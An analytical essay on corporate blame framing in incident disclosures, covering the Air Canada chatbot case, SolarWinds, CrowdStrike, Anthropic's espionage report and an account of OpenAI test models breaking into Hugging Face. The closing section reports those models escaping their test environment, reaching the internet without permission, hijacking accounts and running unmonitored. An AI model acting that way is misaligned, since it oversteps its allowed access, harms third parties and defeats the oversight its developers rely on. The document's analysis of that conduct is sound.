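*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers react when a brand causes harm. People judged the brand less harshly if an algorithm had made the error than if a person had. The researchers explain that people see an algorithm as having less of a mind, and therefore as less responsible. By this account, a company does best if its software looks like a tool. People reacted worse to the brand when the algorithm had human features.

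Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that after an algorithm's error, people reacted better to a brand if technology supervised the algorithm than if humans did. They therefore advise companies not to publicise human supervision, though they accept that it may be an effective way to fix the algorithm. A company that followed this advice would hide the people Nissenbaum wanted to make visible again.

A company might also benefit if people think its AI has a human-like mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), participants who thought the AI had a more human-like mind blamed it more for wrongs based on real events, such as software attaching racist labels to photographs. In some versions, Joo encouraged this belief by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby.

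Participants shifted some blame from the company to the human-like AI when Joo asked them to divide blame among the parties, but they blamed the company no less when they rated each party separately.

The difference matters because, with a fixed total, readers can't assign more blame to one party without assigning less to another. If they have 100 points to distribute and give Larkfield's AI 30 instead of 10, they have 20 fewer for everyone else. On separate scales, they can blame the AI more and Larkfield just as much. People outside an experiment don't have to divide a fixed total, so I find the separate ratings more informative. They suggest that an AI with a personality does little to protect its maker from blame.

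The two studies still found different effects of human features, which hurt the brand in one and reduced the company's share of the blame in part of the other. These are separate outcomes, since a customer can think worse of a brand without having a view on how much blame it deserves. There is better evidence that a company benefits from saying "an algorithm made an error" than that it benefits from saying "our AI has a mind of its own."

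Grammar alone may also affect how much responsibility readers assign to a machine. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) used a story in which a system called Dr. AI gave dangerous health advice. One version presented the AI as the agent and the other as an instrument. Readers with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the first version, while experienced readers did not. Fausey and Boroditsky found a similar effect for Mrs Smith and her candle, but here familiarity with the subject seems to protect against it. Many people who receive a breach letter or a product notice lack that familiarity.

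People may blame a machine less when there is a person at the controls. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described to participants crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mainly blamed whichever had made it. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This is roughly what Elish would predict, and the Uber crash was a case of this kind.

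### Air Canada's chatbot

Few companies have argued as openly as Air Canada that a machine is separate from the company that uses it. It did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid full price and then applied for the discount. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and made a note so that the airline could correct the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

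Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase made the case famous. Popchanovska and colleagues, working from news articles, record it as the airline's own argument, but it was Rivers's account of what the argument implied.

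The argument fails however one describes the chatbot. If it is part of the website, as Rivers saw it, Air Canada published the false statement. If it is more like an employee, Air Canada is no better off, because an employer is generally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. Only something like an independent business could be liable in the airline's place, and a chatbot has no money to pay a claim.

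Air Canada's other, stronger argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. But Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. In November 2022 many companies still used chatbots that gave prewritten answers, so a person may have written the misleading sentence. If so, attributing the sentence to the chatbot obscured an ordinary editing mistake.

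The decision does not bind other courts, but German judges have been similarly unwilling to treat AI output as nobody's statement. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg barred xAI from repeating a claim by its chatbot Grok that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The same month, a court in Frankfurt rejected a medical association's complaint about an AI summary that Google showed above its search results. The court ruled for Google because the summary, read as a whole, was not false, rather than because software had written it.

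### When "the model did it" is accurate

Sometimes an AI system is the right subject for a sentence about harm. Suppose Larkfield uses an AI assistant to forward X-rays to specialists, and the assistant sends 200 patients' X-rays to the wrong dentists. "Our AI assistant sent 200 patients' X-rays to the wrong dentists" is true and useful. "An employee sent them" would be false, while "We sent them" would be true but would leave out the assistant's role, which other clinics using the same assistant need to know about.

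A dog is a better comparison here than Nissenbaum's bullet, because a bullet goes where someone aims it and nobody at Larkfield picked those dentists. A dog can bite a visitor without any instruction from its owner, and "the dog bit him" is the correct description. We still ask why the gate was open and whether the dog had bitten anyone before.

The same sentence is inadequate when Larkfield uses it to explain why the X-rays went to the wrong place. An explanation would have to include the choices people made about the assistant. For example, Larkfield could say, "We let it send files without anyone checking the address, and we never tested it on dentists with similar names." This passes the recoverability test, since a reader can tell whose decisions exposed the X-rays. It also identifies what to fix, whereas without it Larkfield can promise only that the assistant will do better.

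Larkfield could have predicted that an assistant handling thousands of files would misdirect some of them, even if nobody could have predicted what it would do with any particular X-ray. The seller of a 94% accurate tumour detector likewise knows that it will miss some tumours. Larkfield also knew that it had given the assistant permission to send files unchecked, and it didn't need to understand the model to know that. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and when they can't, saying "we don't know why it chose those addresses" is honest and better than telling a confident technical story.

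In 2026, some reporters used the word "rogue" for OpenAI models that had broken into another company's systems. The word implies that the model escaped limits its developer had set, which is a stronger claim than "the model did it". To check that claim, a reader needs to know what the developer had told the model to do, what systems it could access and who was monitoring it.

Cooper and colleagues propose strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. This would make some of these arguments unnecessary, because Larkfield would owe its patients the same amount whether it blamed the assistant, the engineer or bad luck. The company would have less reason to choose its words for a court, but it would still want to reassure customers and investors. Patients would still need the true explanation to decide whether to let the assistant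 handle their next X-ray.

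## Claims that the event was new or that the whole industry was exposed

A company can also explain an incident without blaming a person or a machine. It can claim that nothing like it had happened before or that nobody could have foreseen it (a novelty claim), or it can present the incident as a weakness of the whole industry rather than its own failure (ecosystem framing). Either claim may be true, and both give readers a reason to judge the company less harshly.

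### Why both claims can move blame

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people decide what caused someone's behaviour by looking for whatever is present when the behaviour occurs and absent when it doesn't. He called this covariation. In his model, people judge it using three kinds of information, which he named consensus, distinctiveness and consistency.

Suppose Larkfield's backup server runs a program called VaultKeep, which many other companies also use. A reader wants to know whether the theft was due to a mistake by Larkfield, a flaw in VaultKeep or bad luck.

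| Kelley's term | What the reader asks | Answer that points to Larkfield | Answer that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Have other companies lost records from VaultKeep? | No (low consensus) | Yes, many have (high consensus) |
| Distinctiveness | Does Larkfield lose records only from VaultKeep? | No, from other systems too (low distinctiveness) | Yes (high distinctiveness) |
| Consistency | Has Larkfield lost records from VaultKeep before? | Yes, repeatedly (high consistency) | No, never (low consistency) |

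If Larkfield keeps losing records from every system it runs while its competitors lose none, the reader will blame Larkfield. If every company that uses VaultKeep keeps losing records from it but from no other system, the reader will blame VaultKeep. If this is Larkfield's first loss in ten years, the reader will probably blame the circumstances of that weekend.

"It never happened before" implies low consistency, and "it could have happened to anyone" suggests high consensus. Both imply that the cause lies outside Larkfield. Coombs uses the same reasoning when he warns that a history of similar crises makes a new one more damaging.

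Both claims are weaker than they sound. Consensus depends on what happened to other companies, not on what could have happened. If 500 companies left their VaultKeep servers open and thieves tried all of them, but only Larkfield lost records, then something about Larkfield explains the loss. If thieves tried only Larkfield, we learn very little from the other 499.

A clean record is also weak evidence when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a breach each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The careful company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a breach, and the careless one has about a 60% chance. Ten clean years are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if Larkfield is careful as if it is careless, while a breach in the eleventh year is five times as likely if it is careless.

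The two claims are also hard to reconcile. If the event had never happened before, it had not happened to other companies. Larkfield could mean that it was the first of many victims, but readers could not check that until other companies were affected.

Kelley described how people would reason if they had all this information and used it. Later experiments found that people often make little use of consensus, so "it could have happened to anyone" may persuade fewer readers than the model predicts.

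### Testing a novelty claim

Three questions help to judge whether an event was new in a way that excuses the company:

- **New to whom?** An attack may surprise one company years after its competitors learned to stop it.
- **Was the weakness new, or only the route to it?** A burglar who lands on the roof by parachute has found a new route, but the skylight may have been broken for years.
- **Had anyone warned the company?** An event can be unprecedented without being unforeseen.

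In 2026, OpenAI called an intrusion by its own models "unprecedented", but the questions are easier to apply to two older cases because more is known about them.

### SolarWinds and the sophisticated attacker

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Intruders hid malicious code in Orion updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020, which gave them a way into the networks of customers who installed the updates. The security firm FireEye found the code that December and described it in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

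In a filing to investors on 14 December, SolarWinds blamed a "highly sophisticated, targeted and manual supply chain attack by an outside nation state". The filing is collected with later ones in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). SolarWinds wrote that it "has been advised" of this, without naming the adviser, and added that it had not verified who the attacker was. The attribution held up, as the US government later blamed Russian intelligence.

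Still, calling the attacker a "nation state" also suggests that an ordinary company could not have stopped the attack. "Sophisticated" describes the attacker's skill, but readers can easily take it to mean that the defences were strong. Skilled attackers have no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one will work, so their skill is little evidence of how hard it was to get in.

SolarWinds also changed its description of the attack's size. On 14 December, SolarWinds (2020) told customers it had been advised that the attack was meant to be "narrow" and "extremely targeted" rather than broad. A few weeks later, in *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations*, it called itself one of a growing number of targets of a "broad" operation against software and hardware companies.

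Both descriptions can be true. "Narrow" referred to the use of Orion against selected customers. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of the up to 18,000 customers who downloaded the bad updates. "Broad" referred to the wider campaign, and SolarWinds could quote the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency, who had said people should not think of it as "the SolarWinds campaign". But each word also suited the company when it used it. In December customers wanted to hear that they were probably safe, and by early 2021 it helped SolarWinds to be seen as one of many victims.

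In a January 2021 post, SolarWinds made both claims. It had found the tool that inserted the malicious code, and it called this tool "highly sophisticated and novel". It also wrote that its process for building software was "common throughout the software industry", so other companies might be vulnerable too. The warning was useful because SolarWinds published details that other companies could use to check their own systems.

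The tool seems to have been new to everyone, but attacks of this type had happened before. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, noted that this was "not the first software supply chain compromise". In 2017 attackers had hidden destructive code in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the damage spread to companies around the world. Any maker of widely used software could have taken that as a warning.

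The weakness that let the intruders in may have been older still. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, says the company still didn't know how they had first entered. It lists three likely ways: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or deceiving an employee, such as by phishing. Only the first would have involved anything new. The intruders had also been inside for at least nine months before they tested their tool in October 2019, so the tool's novelty can't explain why nobody noticed them during that time. SolarWinds wrote that stays of months or years are "not uncommon", which is another claim about the industry.

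After the attack, SolarWinds promised to enforce multi-factor authentication strictly, limit employees' access to what they needed, update passwords and tighten its firewalls. Security specialists had recommended all of this for years. The company also began building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, a measure aimed at the part of the attack that was new. The ordinary measures might not have stopped a patient intelligence service, but the promise to adopt them suggests that SolarWinds saw room to improve its ordinary defences as well.

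The claim that the attack was new is most convincing for what happened after the updates went out. FireEye's business is protecting other companies, yet the intruders got into its network before it found the code. Few of SolarWinds' customers could have done better. This is a good defence for the customers, but it explains little about how the code got into Orion.

SolarWinds was still claiming that the attack was new and that the whole industry was exposed in October 2023, when the SEC sued it over its statements about security. Its chief executive wrote that the attackers had used techniques the best experts "had never seen before", and that nobody is immune to "new, advanced threats that have unfortunately become commonplace". A threat that has become commonplace soon stops being new, and once SolarWinds had told the industry what happened, the next company to suffer the same attack could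 no longer call it new.

### Anthropic and the "first" AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model, Claude, to spy on organisations. The group targeted about 30 and broke into a handful. Anthropic was not one of the victims, but readers could reasonably ask why its safeguards had failed.

The central claim of Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), is that the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. The report also refers to "multiple firsts" and "unprecedented integration and autonomy of AI". Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

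Later in the same report, Anthropic wrote that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on freely available tools, and that the attackers' own software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". The two descriptions are compatible if the new element was the share of the work that the AI did. That claim is narrower than "highly sophisticated" suggests, but still important.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected much of the scorn from security researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Meta released such models, so he had an interest too. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quoted the researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying the attackers "aren't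 inventing something new here". Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that many in the industry thought the AI's role was unclear.

Critics complained that the attack was not new and that nobody could check the company's claims. Later evidence has weakened the first complaint. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published ten months later, describes, under the heading "From assistant to orchestrator", a series of operations over six months in which attackers used Claude. The 2025 campaign looks like an early example of a real change in how attackers use AI.

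The complaint that outsiders could not check the report was much stronger. A specialist who writes as djnn pointed out that such reports normally include technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own networks, and that Anthropic's had none. Only Anthropic had the records showing how much Claude did by itself, so outsiders had to take the 80 to 90% figure on trust. They had some reason for caution, because Anthropic at first wrote in the shorter web version that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". Anthropic deserves credit for marking the correction openly, but the mistake exaggerated the speed perhaps a thousandfold, and speed was part of its evidence that a machine had done the work.

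The security firm Volexity and OpenAI had both reported in October that groups they linked to China were using AI in their operations. Both described AI as a helper, so Anthropic's claim that the attack was a "first" can still be true if it refers to how little the humans did. The weakness was not new, since the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it, as people had been doing to chatbots for years.

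Anthropic described the event as unprecedented, but it had also issued the clearest warning. In August it had described criminals using Claude with more human direction than in this event, and in November it wrote that it had predicted further progress but that the speed stood out.

Anthropic also wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", after admitting that it could see only how people used Claude. In Kelley's terms, Anthropic claimed high consensus but had data on only one company. The claim may well have been right, but readers could not have used it to judge whether Claude was easier to misuse than its competitors. Irregular, a contractor that tested Anthropic's models, also made industry-wide claims in 2026.

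### Microsoft and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, shops couldn't take cards and hospitals cancelled operations. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer instead of one program.

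Microsoft, which makes Windows, responded the next day with *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). It wrote that this "was not a Microsoft incident" and called CrowdStrike "an independent cybersecurity company". Two paragraphs after mentioning CrowdStrike's "faulty update", Microsoft drew a lesson for everyone, including the customers whose computers had crashed. It wrote that the outage showed "the interconnected nature of our broad ecosystem", in which it included cloud providers, software companies and customers, and was a reminder to "all of us across the tech ecosystem" to release updates safely.

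Within days Microsoft offered another explanation. *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* quotes a spokesman who told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft "cannot legally wall off its operating system in the same way Apple does". Microsoft attributed this to a 2009 agreement with the European Commission, the EU's competition regulator, to give other security companies the same access to Windows that Microsoft has.

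This claim has some merit, because Microsoft had good reason to expect trouble if it closed the Windows kernel. When it tried to do so in Vista, security companies protested that it had shut them out of "the core of its operating system", in a statement reproduced by the technology newsletter Stratechery. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues in *Mandated Interoperability & Cybersecurity* (2024) that opening Windows created a thriving market for security products but added some risk, and that regulators are making a similar trade-off with phones today.

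But the spokesman claimed more than the agreement supports. Microsoft (2009) promised in paragraph 42 of the undertaking that the Windows interfaces "called on by Microsoft Security Software Products" would be available to other companies' security products. This is a promise of equal treatment, and the paragraph doesn't mention the kernel. Under this wording, Microsoft could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and offered competitors the same arrangement. It was also free to end the undertaking from December 2019, with a year's notice.

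Microsoft had a technical reason for staying in the kernel, which it explained a week later in *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). Security software there can monitor more activity, can start before an attacker's code does and is harder to disable. Microsoft wrote that "many security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft" use kernel drivers for these reasons. The engineering choice was defensible, but the *Journal* had reported a legal obstacle instead of these technical reasons.

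The Commission rejected the accusation. *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* (Armangau, 2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Microsoft was "free to decide on its business model" and had never raised security concerns about the matter. The Commission was defending its own conduct too, but its point fits the text of the undertaking.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) is much more specific. It describes a part of Falcon that expected 21 pieces of information but received only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because no update needed the 21st until 19 July, when Falcon looked for the missing item, read memory that it shouldn't have, and crashed the computer. This was possible because Falcon didn't check the length of the list. The program that validates updates had approved the file because it also expected 21 items.

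CrowdStrike's wording still softens its own part in places. The company writes that the mismatch "evaded multiple layers of build validation and testing", which suggests that the error was hard to find. Its sixth finding is that each such update "should be deployed in a staged rollout", meaning to a few computers first and the rest later. A finding should state what happened, but the reader has to infer from this recommendation that CrowdStrike had sent the file out without those stages. Even so, the company published the defects one by one, with dates for the repairs, and in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) it wrote, "We apologize unreservedly."

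### Did others fail, and who could have prevented it?

The claim that the whole industry was exposed is easier to believe if other companies with the same exposure also failed. Other security companies, including Microsoft, had software in the Windows kernel on 19 July, and their products didn't crash millions of computers that day, which suggests the problem was CrowdStrike's. The claim has more support over a longer period, since a bad update from McAfee, another security company, disabled Windows XP computers around the world in April 2010.

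Apple's computers are a less useful comparison than they seem, because the outage did not test Apple's design. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*, neither macOS nor Linux computers use the file that contained the fault. MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024) makes a good argument for that design. It points out that Apple began moving security software out of its kernel in 2019, and concludes that Macs could not have failed in this way.

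It also matters who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of accidents on that party, because it has the best chance of avoiding the next one. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a patch to detect the mismatch, and six days later it added the missing length check. A staged rollout would have had a greater drawback, because it delays protection against new attacks, but it would have confined the damage to the first group of computers even if nobody had found the bug.

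Microsoft's remedy was slower and more expensive. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), published almost a year after the outage, announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel. Customers could do least, because CrowdStrike did not give them more control over when they received these updates until after the outage.

CrowdStrike therefore had the easiest fix, but Microsoft also had a fairly easy one. In the same 2025 announcement, Microsoft wrote that security companies in its partner programme must now release updates gradually and monitor the results. It could probably have required this earlier, since paragraph 42 does not seem to rule out a safety condition that applies to everyone, including Microsoft.

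These later steps also show that a reader can test whether a claim about an industry has substance by asking what it commits its author to. In July 2024 Microsoft reminded "all of us" to be careful, which committed nobody to anything. In September, after a meeting with security companies, Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) stated that "we all share a responsibility" to be open about how products handle updates, which was only a little better. By June 2025 Microsoft had a rule for its partners and a product of its own to deliver, and an outsider can check whether it kept those promises.

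CrowdStrike used the same framing for the kernel, writing that "significant work remains for the Windows ecosystem" before security products can do without kernel drivers. Much of that work was Microsoft's, so each company had attributed the other's responsibility to the ecosystem.

### The case for blaming the system

Some systemic explanations are legitimate. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents even if everyone involved is competent. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are common. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, since each device is another part that can interact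 with the rest.

The CrowdStrike outage fits this description well. Several small defects caused no harm until a new file triggered them together. Falcon is a safety device, and the validator that should have caught the bad file also had a defect. No single programmer could easily have foreseen the whole sequence, and firing one would not have made the next update safer.

Perrow's theory explains why CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault, but it makes the lack of a staged rollout harder to excuse. If some faults will always get past the tests, a company that can reach millions of computers at once should plan for that. CrowdStrike could have loosened the coupling by sending the file to a thousand computers and waiting an hour. Perrow also thought that the people, including managers, who choose to build and run risky systems and expose others to the danger should answer for that choice.

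Bovens took the problem of many hands from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named it in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a harm, blaming only the person at the top ignores what everyone else did, while blaming the whole group leaves each member with little blame. An outage that involves two large companies, a regulator and thousands of customers raises the same problem.

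Thompson argued that we should still hold individuals responsible according to what they contributed, knew and were free to do, and that "someone else would have done it" is no excuse. In later work he added that people can be responsible for the design of an organisation as well as for particular decisions. Somebody at CrowdStrike could have required staged rollouts for this kind of update, even if no individual caused the crash.

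### True but incomplete

A company's claim that others in its industry had the same weakness may be true, but it is incomplete if it leaves out what the company itself knew about the weakness and what it did about it. Other companies probably did build software the way SolarWinds did, but that doesn't explain how intruders stayed inside SolarWinds' network for so long. The software business is interconnected, as Microsoft said, but Microsoft had helped to decide how those connections worked.

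A common weakness can even make a company look worse, because somebody is more likely to have already pointed it out. An American court ruled on a common weakness in 1932, in a case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Most tugs didn't carry them, but the court still held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

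Larkfield might write that "many companies turn off VaultKeep's password check during tests". It should publish this because other VaultKeep customers need to know. But the explanation would be incomplete unless Larkfield added that it was one of those companies, and that a year earlier it had decided not to buy the tool that would have alerted it.

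## OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the attack only about a week later.

OpenAI (2026) published a statement about the intrusion on 21 July and updated it on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August it followed with a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a 37-page technical report. In the report, OpenAI gave dates that readers can set beside its earlier wording:

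| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | Staff find an administrator-level break-in to an internal service. They repair the service, and the tests resume. |
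| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's main systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to an attack on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models. |

### The first statement

OpenAI titled its July statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title makes the two companies joint subjects and uses the phrase "security incident", without disclosing that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The partnership was real, since staff at both companies were investigating together, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, contributed a friendly quotation.

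The text was franker, attributing the intrusion in its second sentence to "a combination of OpenAI models". According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous AI system the week before but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI named itself within about a day of connecting its models to the intrusion, much faster than the average company in Bisogni's sample of breach letters. It deserves credit for its speed, although it might not have been able to stay silent for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

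OpenAI makes the models the subjects of most sentences about the intrusion itself. They "identified and chained vulnerabilities", "inferred" what Hugging Face might be hosting and were "hyperfocused" on solving their test. OpenAI appears as "we" mainly when it is measuring, investigating or expressing gratitude. This is fair as a description, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target and OpenAI disclosed one decision that people had made beforehand. It had run the test without the filters that stop its public models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, and it wrote that it had left other safeguards off "intentionally".

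OpenAI also called the test environment "highly isolated", without mentioning the 5 July break-in at a service that the models used there. Some of OpenAI's leaders had known about the break-in for two weeks, so evidence found later doesn't explain the omission, but whoever wrote the statement may not yet have connected the two events.

The most misleading sentence is "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." It follows a description of what the models did on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader will naturally take "this anomalous activity" to mean the intrusion there. But Hugging Face had discovered that intrusion and announced it three days before OpenAI's alert. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the technical report describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's staff connected the two only after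 they found Hugging Face login details among the models' files and asked Hugging Face about them.

In the next paragraph of the statement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure, so it was not hiding this. But OpenAI already knew the order of events on 21 July. The word "internally" was a choice of emphasis that made OpenAI look more watchful than it had been.

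OpenAI called the intrusion "unprecedented" and wrote that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", a phrase that could also be used to advertise its models. It encouraged defenders to apply for access to those models and listed giving Hugging Face access among its remedies. Security teams may well need these tools, since attackers will have them too. According to OpenAI, however, Hugging Face had already begun to investigate with open-source models of its own.

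The statement contained no apology. In Benoit's terms, it offered corrective action without mortification. It also included a sales pitch. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also wrote that if he had committed such a hack, lawyers rather than his marketing team would have written his press release.

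Delangue's tone changed within days. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. He agreed that the attack was unprecedented, but concluded that it "deserves an unprecedented response". Calling an incident unprecedented can therefore increase a company's obligations as well as excuse the company.

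Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was continuing. The next day a spokesperson again called the incident "unprecedented". By then the word had appeared in headlines. Straight Arrow quotes one from the television station ABC7, which reported that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own in an 'unprecedented' hack".

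### Corrections after a week

OpenAI's updates in late July changed some of the details in its statement. On 21 July it had called the more capable of the two models a "pre-release model", which suggests that it planned to release the model to customers. On 28 July it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and that no models "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

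That sentence was accurate, but it covered only the attack on Hugging Face and left out the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product. In August OpenAI reported that a model from the same family as Astra, its next product, had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems, though it was not the version OpenAI planned to sell.

OpenAI also changed how it described the credentials. In its first statement, it wrote that the models had used "stolen credentials". A week later it wrote that they had used "publicly exposed credentials" on other services, and in August it applied the same phrase to the Hugging Face logins with which the intrusion began. Presumably it changed the wording because it had found out where the logins came from. The new phrase also shifts some of the blame from the thief to whoever left the logins exposed. "Stolen" was still the right word for the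 secret credentials that the models later took from inside Hugging Face.

The updates also described a larger incident than OpenAI had first reported. OpenAI disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests, but wrote that it had found nothing else of similar severity or scale. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May.

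OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in its August technical report, where it wrote that agents "issued write requests using these tokens" and that it had no evidence of a link to the July intrusion. An engineer would understand that the agents had been acting through other people's accounts, but most other readers would need a word like "hijacked" to notice.

### "Should have" and "could have"

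On 26 August OpenAI admitted in a blog post and a technical report that it had missed warnings, but the wording differed. It wrote in the blog post that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and in the technical report that the same signals "could have" done so.

"Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" means that OpenAI fell short. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, called the difference important in a long critique, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). The difference cannot reflect new evidence, because OpenAI published both versions together and the blog post refers readers to the report for the signals.

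Neither document contains an apology, but OpenAI wrote in the blog post that "this incident should never have occurred", and the report has no equivalent sentence. This may be because lawyers had more influence over the report, which mentions that outside counsel took part in the response, or because different teams wrote the two documents.

The blog post uses a more contrite verb than the report but omits a damaging fact. Only the report mentions that on 27 June, on-call staff worked out that agents in a cybersecurity test were using an improvised message board and advised that the test could go on. The blog post's timeline jumps from 26 June to 4 July.

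Staff identified the message board on 27 June, which also weakens the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" in both documents. They lacked only the knowledge of what the agents would do next. Both documents describe the "signals" as failing to trigger a response, which suggests a technical fault, although people had seen the signals and judged them unimportant.

OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the break-in of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This is a real explanation, though an unflattering one, because it means that what two groups of staff had seen never reached the people in charge. OpenAI is less clear about who decided to restart testing. According to the report, the tests "resumed on July 7". In the blog post, OpenAI uses the same verb but later adds that "we restarted" the tests, which identifies the company as the actor and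 so passes the recoverability test at that level. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a test or approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

Reporters named OpenAI where its own wording had left out the subject. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Constantin's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), went further than OpenAI had, because an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

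OpenAI did give some support for that headline. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous plans, but it was not running it on these tests. It estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is a generous admission, because it lets outsiders measure the effect of the omission. It also exposes a gap in OpenAI's reasons for leaving safeguards off. Testers have to remove filters that block a model in order to measure what it can do, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered any scores.

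A month later it emerged that employees had asked for better monitoring. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report based on emails and anonymous accounts from workers. Two employees had told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

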